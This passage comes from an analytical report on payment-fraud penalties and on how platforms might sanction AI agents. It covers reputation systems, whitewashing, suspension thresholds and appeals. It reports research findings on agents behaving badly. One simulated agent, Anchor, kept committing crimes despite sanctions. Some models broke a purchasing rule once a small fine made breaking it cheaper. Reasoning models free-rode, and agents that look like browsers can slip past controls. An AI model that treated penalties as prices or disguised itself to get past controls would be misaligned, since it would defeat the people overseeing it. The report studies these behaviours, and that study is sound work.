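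Visa monitors the tests separately from ordinary fraud. It uses its own model to classify payment attempts as tests, and counts them whether or not the bank approved them. A merchant crosses the limit when it has at least 300,000 tests in a month and they make up at least 20% of its payment attempts. Stripe, a payment processor, says Visa doesn't charge fines for this category, while Checkout.com, another processor, lists the same $8 fee as for ordinary fraud.

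Card testing is counted separately, but it can still raise the victim's main ratio. Suppose a shop has 100,000 payments a month and 900 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 0.9%. Criminals make 50,000 attempts at its checkout, and banks approve 400. If 350 of those lead to both a fraud report and a dispute in the same month, the shop's total rises to 1,600 out of 100,400 payments, or 1.59%. The shop is then classed as excessive, though the attack was a sixth of the size that would trigger the card-testing limit.

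Refunding all 400 payments before anyone disputed them would reduce the total, perhaps to 1,250, or about 1.2%. The fraud reports would remain, though, unless the shop acted almost at once. Stripe's *Monitoring program FAQ* explains that a refund prevents a report only if it goes through as a reversal, which typically means within two hours of the charge.

Card testers want to find working cards and have no particular interest in harming the shop. A rival trying to harm it would leave the same record, and neither Visa's formula nor its two exclusions account for a merchant under attack.

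A reasonable argument for penalising the merchant, even though it is the victim, is that only the merchant can add a puzzle, a login or a limit on attempts to its own checkout, and it might not bother without a penalty. Website owners had no such incentive in the 2016 subscription bombing. But a small shop may not have the staff to react within hours, and an employee whom Stripe quotes concedes that the networks' programmes "can be punitive".

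The defences also affect honest agents. Stripe advises merchants to use CAPTCHAs, require logins, limit how many customers one network address can create, and filter out certain kinds of software. A shopping agent that runs in a shared data centre could fail all four.

### The payments nobody can check

A company that declines a payment never learns whether it was legitimate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. A company that blocks payments with a fraud model can count the frauds it missed, because cardholders complain about them, but not the legitimate payments it blocked. A stricter model therefore always seems better in the company's records, which show the drop in fraud but not the lost customers.

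Retraining makes this worse. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), the standard practice is to train each new fraud model on the frauds that earlier models missed and on everything they blocked, with every blocked case labeled as fraud. If a filter blocks legitimate shopping agents because they fill in forms too fast, the next model learns that fast form-filling is a sign of fraud.

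The remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments that would be blocked and see whether they turn out to be fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how Stripe could do this. In its example of a million payments, the system blocks those that score above 50, except for a random 5% of them.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
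| Honest | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Outcome unknown | 0 | 95,000 |
| Total | 900,000 | 100,000 |

Without the release, the right-hand column would be entirely unknown. Of the 5,000 released payments, 1,000 proved honest, so about 20% of all blocked payments probably were too. Each released payment stands for 20 blocked ones, so the 100,000 blocked payments include about 80,000 frauds and 20,000 honest payments. The model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and wrongly flags about 20,000 of 910,000 honest payments, or 2.2%. When Stripe retrains the model, it counts each released payment 20 times and leaves out the other blocked payments.

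The releases let through 4,000 additional frauds, on top of the 10,000 that the model missed anyway. Releasing only 1% would let through about 800 frauds and still measure the share of honest payments to within about 2.5 percentage points. Retraining needs more data, and the company can get some of it by releasing certain kinds of payments more often. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests releasing more payments where the expected cost is low or the model's prediction is uncertain. For example, a processor might release half of the suspicious payments under $10 and 1% of those over $500, then count each released payment twice in the first group and 100 times in the second.

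Insurers can learn whether a claim was honest by investigating it, without letting anyone off. But they tend to investigate only the most suspicious claims, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this can teach them the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their fraud scores. If one claim scores 0.5 and nine others score 0.05 each, an insurer picking one of the ten would choose the most suspicious claim about 53% of the time, rather than every time. A marketplace can review suspended agents the same way, as long as their logs show what they did. Where the logs can't show whether a suspension was justified, as when an agent was suspended for what it might do next, the marketplace would have to release the agent to find out.

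Dispute data also contains errors. Some cardholders don't notice small frauds, and others dispute purchases they made, which makes honest sales look like fraud. Chargebacks911 advertised that more than 80% of people who file chargebacks are defrauding the merchant, but it sold help in fighting chargebacks, so that figure deserves little weight.

Only companies that release payments can measure their false declines, so central banks and academics depend heavily on what those companies publish. Stripe's 99.9% figure implies that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest payments, far below the 2.2% in Manapat's example, which uses round numbers for illustration. Stripe reported the figure itself, and it covers only Stripe's own filter, so the customer's bank may decline more honest payments.

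### Shopping agents at the checkout

Visa has warned that agents set off older fraud systems. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, has now published figures on agents for July to September 2026 from the banking, gaming, technology and travel sites it protects. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions included no verified identity. About 65% of Arkose's customers had seen agents on sensitive pages such as logins, registrations and checkouts.

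This count comes from Arkose, a vendor that benefits if companies find agents hard to tell apart. Arkose also decided which sessions were legitimate, so the 97.7% excludes any honest agent it mistook for an attacker. It classed 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots.

Instinct, one of the agents in the report, uses techniques that attackers also use, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk. Arkose linked none of them to an attack. A site that blocked every session at those risk levels would turn away nearly all Instinct visits without stopping any known attack. Muse, Meta's agent, appears on networks as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes it harder for conventional controls to notice. Its sessions rose more than 30-fold in September, also without a linked attack. If sites block agents that look automated and admit those that look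 like browsers, developers will have good reason to disguise their agents.

A shop could use random release to find out how risky these customers are. Suppose it lets through 600 agent purchases that its filter would normally block, each worth at most $30. If none is fraudulent, the shop can be about 95% confident that the fraud rate among such purchases is below 0.5%. It would lose at most $18,000, and it could stop after the first few frauds. Disputes would take some weeks to arrive, and the result would hold only until attackers learned to imitate those agents.

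### Signatures for agents

The card networks want agents to identify themselves instead, as Visa's approved agents do by signing their requests. Cloudflare's Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on a signing method called Web Bot Auth. A company like Cloudflare that filters a merchant's traffic can therefore check the signatures of both.

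Visa's version carries more than a name. According to HapaKenya's *Visa launches ‘Trusted Agent Protocol’ to secure AI-driven commerce* (2025), the signed message can contain three kinds of information:

- a statement that the agent is trusted and intends to buy a product
- data on whether the customer already has an account or some other relationship with the merchant
- payment details in the form that the merchant's checkout prefers

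With this, the merchant can skip tests meant for bots and recognise a regular customer who has sent an agent. It can also judge signed agents by their own dispute records, so a fast checkout or a data-centre address no longer counts against them.

Visa acts here as the trusted authority that Douceur showed an open system would need to keep out fake identities. This makes signatures hard to counterfeit, but honest agents outside the scheme become worse off as merchants come to expect them. Arkose's count suggests that most are still outside almost a year after Visa's October 2025 launch, although many of the sessions it counted were logins and registrations rather than purchases.

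A signature also can't show that the customer wanted the purchase. A thief who takes over someone's account with an approved agent can shop through the agent, and the merchant will see a valid signature. An honest agent may order the wrong thing. If the customer disputes the charge, the dispute counts towards the merchant's ratio like any other, because Visa's two exclusions don't cover purchases by agents. A merchant near 1.5% therefore has a reason to refuse agents even when it can identify them.

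### Where the comparison fails

Most agent reputation systems have no dispute process. In a card dispute, the customer makes a claim, the merchant sends evidence and a bank decides. Under the Ethereum standard ERC-8004, an agent can attach a reply to a bad rating, but nobody rules on who is right. Card networks ignore the bank's decision when they calculate a merchant's dispute ratio. Agent marketplaces don't have to wait months for a bank, so they could remove complaints that their own reviewers reject. That would treat sellers more fairly than Visa treats merchants.

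Card payments also have a party that must bear the loss. EU law generally requires the cardholder's bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, as Berryman notes. Refunds give banks a reason to prevent fraud and customers a reason to report it, which keeps the records fairly complete. Someone who pays an agent in a digital currency usually has no bank that can return the money, and may see no point in complaining. A low complaint rate on a marketplace that uses these payments could mean that its agents are honest or that victims don't report fraud.

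Finally, a card fraud has a price. Suppose a shop sells goods for $100 that cost it $80. An honest sale earns $20 and a fraudulent one loses $80, so the shop should block a payment when

chance of fraud × $80 > chance of an honest sale × $20

which is true when the chance of fraud exceeds 20%. A shop that also expects honest customers to leave for good after a decline would set the bar higher. No comparable sum exists for an agent that leaks a customer's medical records or floods a stranger's mailbox, and the person harmed may not be the one who hired it.

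A payment's known price also makes random release safe for cards, because the processor can estimate the cost of the released frauds in advance and decide to accept it. A released agent may act thousands of times before anyone complains, so a marketplace that wanted to test its own suspensions this way would have to limit what the agent could spend or access. It would also need the consent of the customers it exposed, or money set aside to compensate them. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how to learn from blocked e-commerce payments, calls for human review and a means of redress in any real deployment. The card industry had much of that before it automated its decisions.

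## Does suspending an agent change anything?

Card networks can discipline a merchant because the merchant has money and a business to lose. An AI agent usually has neither, so a ban that would ruin a shopkeeper may not punish an agent. Whether suspending the agent achieves anything depends on the platform's goal.

### Three purposes

A suspension can stop the agent now, deter it or others from future abuse, and warn future partners.

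Stopping the agent is the easiest thing for a suspension to do. When ClawHub bans a publisher, it revokes the account's access tokens and hides its skills. This doesn't require the agent to understand why it was banned, and it works until the offender returns under another name.

Deterrence works only if someone learns of the penalty, dislikes it and can change the behaviour. A human seller meets all three conditions. With an agent, the program may never receive notice of the penalty, but the principal who does can rewrite the program's instructions.

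A warning is useful only if the record still applies to the agent the next customer will get. Good ratings for a translation agent mean little if its principal replaced the model last night.

### The case against reputation for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation can't work for agents built on language models. They list eight things a reputation system needs: a lasting identity, steady behaviour, repeated dealings, memory, observable conduct, sensitivity to punishment, costly replacement, and onlookers who learn from the punishment. They argue that humans roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body that lasts, suffers and can't be copied.

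They give four reasons why agents don't:

- An agent is a bundle of parts. Its operator can replace the model, prompt, memory or tools and keep the name.
- Its character comes largely from its instructions, so a new prompt can produce different behaviour, and long conversations can make it drift.
- Using a model doesn't change its weights, so punishment teaches it nothing permanent. Notes about the punishment sit in an outside memory that the operator can erase.
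- Anyone with the configuration can run a thousand copies or start a fresh one in seconds.

An operator can keep a trusted name and change the agent behind it, or drop a punished name and start again under a new one. A stranger can also imitate a trusted agent closely enough to benefit from its reputation. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states. Courts have never settled who is responsible in cases involving the disorder.

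They also imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may apologise and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. An operator could make the lesson last by putting it in the agent's permanent instructions, but then the operator, not the agent, has responded to the penalty.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that companies have no bodies either, yet they care about their reputations. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's shareholders lose money, its managers can face prosecution and its employees can lose their jobs. But this reply also counts against their argument, because most agents today have an owner who can lose money too.

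A related objection is that platforms can punish the operator. Hu and colleagues accept that this works where a service has an identifiable operator. They expect it to get harder as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top may be blamed for acts they barely understood or controlled. It fails when nobody is responsible, as with an abandoned agent that keeps running or an agent created by another agent. Hu and colleagues believe the web is moving in this direction, but that is a forecast, and nearly all the suspensions described so far fell on accounts that a person or company had opened.

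Others object that models are becoming more stable and may eventually learn from experience. Hu and colleagues answer that a stable model is still easy to swap or copy, and that continuous learning would make past behaviour a worse guide to future behaviour. The answer is fair, but one of their four reasons would not apply to a model that remembered penalties.

One proposal is to constrain agents beforehand instead of rating them afterwards. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, and any change to that configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with its declared behaviour and restrict, quarantine or terminate it if the two differed.

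Hu and colleagues leave open how fine-grained the link should be. If every change counted, a principal who fixed a small bug would lose years of good ratings. Automatic termination is itself an automated sanction, so the monitoring software would need a low false positive rate.

### RepuNet

An experiment with simulated agents suggests that reputation can change how they behave. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a reputation system, RepuNet, and tested it on groups of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. Some agents started out favoring the group's interests and others their own. After each meeting, an agent described its partner in writing, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to deal with it again. Agents could also gossip about one another.

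The agents played three games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the second, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that inconvenienced them but helped the community. In the third, an agent that had received an investment could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

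| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

This large effect shows that agents can take account of reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that the experiment had permanent identities, stable configurations and no attackers, conditions they say open markets lack.

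The table also shows that gossip added little. Agents did nearly as well when they relied only on their own dealings, and in the energy-saving game about 90% of the gossip was positive. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents avoid partners who have cheated them than that public warnings protect strangers. The difference matters in a marketplace, where a customer may meet each seller only once.

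### Why a game is weaker evidence than a market

Agents in RepuNet could not leave and return under new names, and no principal could earn real money by rewriting an agent's prompt. In a market, a principal can weigh the profit from fraud against the likely penalty and instruct the agent accordingly.

Models may also recognise these games. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), small Qwen 2.5 models played a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, as theory suggests. But they didn't give less when told it was the last round, although a selfish player would. Teo concludes that they recall a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working out their interests in the one they are playing. This may not hold for stronger models, since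 larger models in a benchmark that Teo cites did defect in the last round.

Changing partners also makes cooperation harder. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and found that repeated play with one partner led to cooperation, which fell sharply when partners varied. The best ways to sustain cooperation were contracts and mediators that players could let decide for them.

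*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) identifies two more ways agent marketplaces differ from the usual theory. The platform receives noisy, biased complaints instead of the truth, and a language model may not respond to incentives as a rational seller would. A penalty designed to deter the cleverest cheat may therefore have no effect on an agent that follows its prompt.

### Punishments that failed or hit cooperators

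Teo also let players punish one another. Each player started a round with 20 tokens and could spend one token to take three from another player. In human groups, this option raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In Teo's simulations, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

At three of the six model sizes, the agents punished generous players more than selfish ones. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, players received about 0.6 more punishment points for each additional token they gave. The largest model mostly punished players who gave little. Teo calls the pattern unstable, and the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish how agents behave in general.

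Agents may also prefer to leave the punishing to others, because punishing leaves the punisher worse off while everyone benefits from the better behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes this problem in a game where agents chose each round whether to join a group whose members could punish one another. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, report that conventional models in that experiment contributed 69–94% of the maximum, while reasoning models contributed 27–63% and explicitly reasoned towards free-riding.

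Ng and Shen set up a market in which 18 self-interested agents had to trade goods to earn anything, and compared several ways of keeping them honest. In one, agents could pay to punish cheats. A neutral mediator that carried out trades for the agents did best, and it prevents cheating instead of punishing it. A platform that suspends agents by rule doesn't depend on their willingness to punish, because they don't have to pay for enforcement.

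### One agent that took 54 penalties

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested rule-based sanctions on ten Grok agents in a simulated town. The agents could work, talk, vote, steal, set fires, and punch or intimidate one another. They could also report crimes, and a proven report automatically lowered the offender's Influence, a score that also determined its pay.

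One agent, Anchor, had a profile instructing it to "manufacture productive conflict". In the main test of sanctions, it committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it had been instructed to create. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

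Anchor could still expect to gain from crime despite the penalties, so its behaviour doesn't prove that agents ignore them. An intimidation gained 80 points of Influence and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had led to a penalty, the expected loss would have been about 69 points per intimidation. Victims and witnesses would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations (80 / 210) to wipe out the gain. The penalty also left Anchor free to act, which a suspension would have prevented while it lasted.

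The other nine agents were easier to deter. In an earlier study in the same town, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when proof depended on witnesses and 9 when a signed record proved every valid report. In the main test, they committed 28 with witnesses and 11 with the record. Each agent's prompt explained how enforcement worked, so this explanation may have deterred them more than the penalties did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran each condition only five times, and two of them designed the record system they were testing.

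In a further study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and programmed the one that ran the town to cheat. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints from real agents. When every organisation checked the record for itself, none of those false reports succeeded. These results follow largely from the study's design, but they show how easily a platform that competes with the agents it judges could abuse its sanctions.

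### Penalties the agent reads about

Agents may respond to a penalty that falls on someone else. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on choosing a supplier for a company. The rules required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one cost $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one cost $2,800. When the prompt mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always followed the rule. When the prompt added an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, its compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine.

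The small fine seems to have acted as a price for breaking the rule, and paying it was cheaper than complying. Five of the twelve models followed the rule every time despite the fine, so the effect depends on the model.

News of other companies' penalties also increased compliance. When the rule was worded less firmly and enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Mentioning in the prompt that a similar company had been fined raised this to 92%, and raised Gemini's compliance from 12% to 80%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

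Hu and colleagues argue that agents can't learn from one another's punishment because each has only its own context. Okamoto's results suggest that they can if someone adds news of the punishment to that context. A platform could publish its penalties, but a dishonest principal could keep them out of its agent's prompt. In Okamoto's experiment, the fine fell on the company, so the agent was weighing a cost to its principal and not to itself.

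### Cheap names and honest newcomers

Whitewashing undermines all three purposes. The offender is soon back at work under a new name, has lost little, and nothing warns others about its past. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that whitewashing also harms people who have never cheated.

In one model, a large group of players meets in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see how the player behind each name has behaved under that name, but players can take a new name for free.

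The table compares a market that trusts newcomers with one in which established agents cheat every newcomer once. The comparison is for an agent that stays for ten rounds and meets only established agents while it is a newcomer.

| Agent's conduct | Newcomers trusted | Newcomers cheated once |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, keeps one name | 10 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Cheats every round under a new name | 20 | 0 |

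If newcomers are trusted, cheating earns twice as many points as honesty. If they aren't, an established agent that cheats once gains 1 point but loses 2 in the next round, when it returns as a newcomer. Honesty then earns more, but an honest newcomer still loses 2 points because others might cheat. On average, it recovers 1 of those points later by mistreating another newcomer. An agent that came for a single job would have no chance to recover any.

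Friedman and Resnick call this convention paying dues. They also considered a kinder rule, under which everyone trusts newcomers until somebody cheats and then everybody stops cooperating, but a single mistake or vandal would end all cooperation. They proved that, in a large group where mistakes sometimes happen, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than making newcomers pay dues.

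Agent marketplaces impose costs on new agents through low rankings, delayed payouts and low starting scores. To deter whitewashing, in which a sanctioned agent returns under a new identity, those costs have to exceed what a fraud brings in. If a fraud yields $500, an honest new agent that earns $20 a day would have to forgo 25 days' income just to match that amount.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which lets the market trust newcomers but excludes those who expect to earn little. The other is a certificate that gives each person one permanent name per market without revealing who they are. An agent market would have to issue certificates to principals, because a principal can create any number of agents. It would also need an authority that could tell principals apart.

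### Whom to punish

Penalizing an agent's identity may hurt nobody. If a fraudster's agent has a free name, no savings and no loyal customers, the fraudster loses only a few minutes when it is suspended. The same suspension can badly hurt an honest owner whose customers know the agent by name. Although Joe Thomas's Muse agent lost nothing when Meta mistook it for a hacker, Thomas reported losing work.

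A penalty on the principal can deter, because the principal chooses the model, writes the instructions and receives the money. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, whose sanctions did little to stop Anchor, also note that courts, contracts and regulation can still reach the organisations that run agents. If a platform can recognise a principal across accounts, the principal can't clear its record by giving an agent a new name. Warnings also become more useful, because customers learn who runs the agent even if its model has changed.

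The platform first has to know who the principal is. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that leading vendors of agent-identity systems already tie each agent to a verified person or organisation. It also points out that a system could keep owners accountable without identifying them to every business, by revealing the owner only to a legal authority under due process. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would work at scale.

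Punishing the principal is fair only for things the principal could have prevented. If a stranger hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the platform may need to stop the agent at once without penalising its principal. If an agent has no principal, the only purpose of a sanction is to stop the agent, which platforms can do by refusing its requests and revoking its credentials.

A penalty on a shared account also harms customers who did nothing wrong. If one of 25 customers who share a provider account commits fraud, closing the account punishes the other 24 and may harm the fraudster no more than it harms them. The threat of closure gives the company that holds the account a reason to check its customers, as Google's rules do for newsletter services. But the company can remove the right customer only if the provider identifies them and gives it time to act.

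## Which safeguards reduce the damage, and what do they cost?

A platform that can't be certain whether an agent broke the rules risks either punishing an innocent agent or leaving an offender active. How sure it needs to be before imposing a sanction depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### How sure a platform should be

Let p be the probability that the agent is guilty. Let A be the harm of punishing it if it is innocent, and B the harm of leaving it active if it is guilty. On average, suspending the agent does (1 − p) × A of harm and leaving it alone does p × B. Suspending does less harm when

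p × B > (1 − p) × A

Adding p × A to both sides gives p × (A + B) > A, so the platform should suspend when

p > A / (A + B)

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs an innocent owner $1,000 and an active offender does $9,000 of damage. The threshold for suspending an agent is then a 10% chance that it is an offender (1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000)). The shop that blocked payments with more than a 20% chance of fraud applied the same rule, with harms of $20 and $80.

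A bar of 10% permits many wrongful suspensions. In the marketplace where 32% of flagged agents were abusive, suspending every flagged agent would cost innocent owners $995,000 and prevent about $4.3 million of damage. The suspensions are therefore justified under the rule, even though about two in three of the suspended agents did nothing wrong. If only 0.1% of all agents in the marketplace were abusive, 9% of flagged agents would be abusive, and suspending them would do more harm than good.

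Nobody knows A and B exactly, but only their ratio matters. If B is between 3 and 30 times A, the bar is between 25% and about 3%, so a precision of 32% is enough either way. The platform also has to estimate p by checking a sample of agents with a given detector score and counting the offenders, because a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of guilt.

### Why penalties should start small

If the platform replaces the suspension with a short, reversible hold, A might fall from $1,000 to $100. The bar for acting then drops to 100 / 9,100, or about 1.1%, so the platform can act on much weaker evidence. Holding all the flagged agents in the marketplace would cost innocent owners $99,500 instead of $995,000.

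This works only if someone investigates during the hold. A platform that releases every agent after a few hours might prevent only $900 of an offender's damage, which puts the bar back at 100 / 1,000, or 10%. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches 90% of the offenders during the hold and wrongly suspends 5% of the innocent agents. The hold and review then prevent about $8,190 of damage per offender and cost each innocent owner about $150 on average, so the bar is 1.8%.

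Narrowing a penalty has a similar effect. If the platform suspects an agent of overcharging, it can block the agent's payments and let it finish its other work. But if one of 25 customers on a shared account is a fraudster, banning the whole account costs the other 24 customers $24,000 to prevent $9,000 of damage. That is a bad trade even when the platform is certain that one of the 25 is guilty, unless the company that holds the account refuses to remove the culprit.

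B should include only the damage that the penalty prevents. If a suspended fraudster returns under a new name the next day, the suspension might prevent only $500 of damage, and the bar rises to 1,000 / 1,500, or 67%. Marketplaces with free identities therefore need better evidence before a long suspension, though frustration with returning offenders probably leads them to accept weaker evidence.

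Platforms may also suspend agents on too little evidence because the owner bears most of the cost of a wrongful suspension. A marketplace that counts only the $50 in fees it would lose would set its threshold at a 0.6% chance of guilt. It would then suspend an agent with a 1% chance of guilt, causing $990 of expected harm to prevent $90. Appeals, laws and published error rates can make platforms take the owner's losses into account.

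### Comparing the safeguards

The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from email, card payments and human sellers, since nobody appears to have tested them on a live marketplace for agents.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration from independent reporters | False or mistaken complaints | The first victims wait until others complain |
| Evidence of a real interaction | Complaints and ratings from people who never used the agent | Injured bystanders can't supply it |
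| Penalties for false reports | Deliberate framing | Honest people report less |
| Notice with reasons | Mistakes that an honest owner could fix | Offenders learn what to avoid |
| Human appeal | False positives | Reviewers' time |
| Restoring the score after an appeal | A second punishment for the same false evidence | Some offenders get a clean record |
| Published error rates | Platforms that ignore the harm to innocent owners | Checking a sample, and bad publicity |

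Corroborating complaints are strong evidence of abuse when the reporters are independent. Suppose 0.5% of agents are abusive, and a customer of an abusive agent is 20 times as likely to complain as a customer of an honest one. Ignoring customers who stay silent, one complaint raises the probability that the agent is abusive to 9%, two raise it to 67% and three to 98%. One complaint would therefore justify a hold, but a suspension would require at least two.

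Four complaints from accounts that one rival owns are no stronger evidence than one complaint. A platform that treats them as independent will be more than 99.8% sure that an innocent agent is guilty. Counting agents as independent witnesses is especially risky. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or roughly 88 agents per person.

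A platform can also choose its own witnesses by asking a random sample of the agent's recent customers. If a rival controls four of 400 customer accounts, a sample of ten will include at least one of them less than 10% of the time. But many customers won't answer, and an agent with six customers has too few to sample.

Requiring evidence of a real interaction would remove most ratings on the Ethereum registries, because about 99% have none. It would not have stopped the attack that the British Amazon seller described, because his attackers placed real orders. The requirement would also exclude reports from people who never hired the agent, such as the owners of the nine flooded mailboxes, so a platform has to accept other proof from them, such as the messages they received. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign a record of what its own agents did and add it to a shared log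 that nobody can alter unnoticed. The signature commits the signer to one version of events but doesn't prove that the event happened. If the buyer's and seller's records conflict, the platform knows that one is wrong, but not which.

Fines or bans for false reports deter little if the platform seldom catches anyone. A milder penalty is to ignore a proven false reporter's complaints for a while. This does little harm to an honest person who made a mistake, but it makes the account useless to an attacker, although the attacker can still buy new ones.

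Telling owners why they were sanctioned helps those who want to comply. The Moltbook operator who learned that scripts must solve puzzles rebuilt the agent. jungwuk, whose account OpenAI closed over child-safety content, could only guess which request had caused the closure. Offenders may also learn from the reasons, but the value of secrecy varies. In the dilution example, hiding the threshold raised the cost of burying 30 complaints from $40 to $280, which a profitable fraudster can afford. Hiding the signals that reveal bulk-registered accounts is worth much more, because offenders could change those signals at once if they knew them.

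A platform can name the event and the rule it broke while keeping its thresholds and technical signals private. This doesn't help an honest owner whose agent was flagged for running on a timer, because that signal stays hidden. Only a reviewer who can see the signal can correct the mistake, so platforms that hide more rely more on appeals.

Having people review appeals costs much less than having them decide every ban. If each review took ten minutes, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would take about 66,000 hours, compared with 1.9 million hours for all its bans. At $30 an hour, reviewing the appeals would cost about $2 million, or $47 for each of the 42,000 bans it reversed. Anthropic doesn't publish how long its reviews take, so these figures are rough, but a short review is probably worth paying for wherever a wrongful ban costs its victim hundreds of dollars.

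The platform must also decide whether a suspension stays in place during an appeal. Lifting it would give every offender a reason to appeal, while keeping it harms innocent owners for as long as the review takes. A fast review reduces both problems.

Winning an appeal doesn't help for long if the false evidence still counts against the agent. If one malicious zero pushed an agent below the threshold, the agent would still be below it at the next scan. The British seller says Amazon acted on the same accusation again after restoring his listing. The platform has to remove the overturned event from the score and from the data that trains the next detector. Because reviewers sometimes clear offenders, it should keep the event in a separate file, where a later reviewer can see whether the owner has won five similar appeals.

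Publishing error rates takes little work. Checking the 200 flagged agents used to measure the marketplace's 32% precision would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Where logs can't show which agents were innocent, the platform would also have to release some at random, as card processors can do with blocked payments. The larger obstacle is that a company admitting a 10% error rate looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. The EU's Digital Services Act partly removes this disadvantage by requiring all but small companies to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation.

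### Appeals in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take over more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

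Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English from Portugal, had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram when Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She tried identity papers, an FTC complaint and LinkedIn messages to Meta employees, but recovered the accounts only after the Times intervened. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright, and then reinstated him.

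Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about, so those cases are poor evidence against the new ones. But Meta's figures don't show that an AI can review appeals against another AI's decisions, since the same signal may mislead both. A slightly less accurate reviewer who looks at different evidence would correct more of the resulting mistakes.

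In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, the OpenAI customer Vetalsmirnov reports losing an API account and a personal ChatGPT subscription, and says the appeal was rejected "within seconds". A person could hardly have studied the case in that time, but only OpenAI knows how it decided. The API account ran a small Telegram bot that had written roughly 200 video scripts over several months. The bot had other users, so one of them could have sent something that broke the rules without the owner's knowledge. After the public post, a staff member reviewed the support case and moved the discussion to private support, so the outcome isn't known.

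Outside attention also helped Joe Thomas and the developer Noah. In these cases, the official route had failed people whom the companies later reinstated. The outcomes may not be typical of appeals, because journalists tend to report the cases they helped to solve.

### EU law

Three EU laws may give the operator of a suspended agent a right to reasons or a review. They protect people and companies, not the agent itself.

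| Rule | What it requires | Whom it protects | Does an agent's operator qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A statement of reasons, including whether the service used automation | Users whose content or account a hosting service restricts | Probably, for content that the agent posts or lists |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A free complaint within at least six months, which software alone may not decide | Users of online platforms, except small platforms | Probably, on a large marketplace or social network |
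| Digital Services Act, Article 23 | Platforms must stop processing reports for a time, after a warning, from people who often send clearly baseless ones | The targets of false reports | Yes, indirectly |
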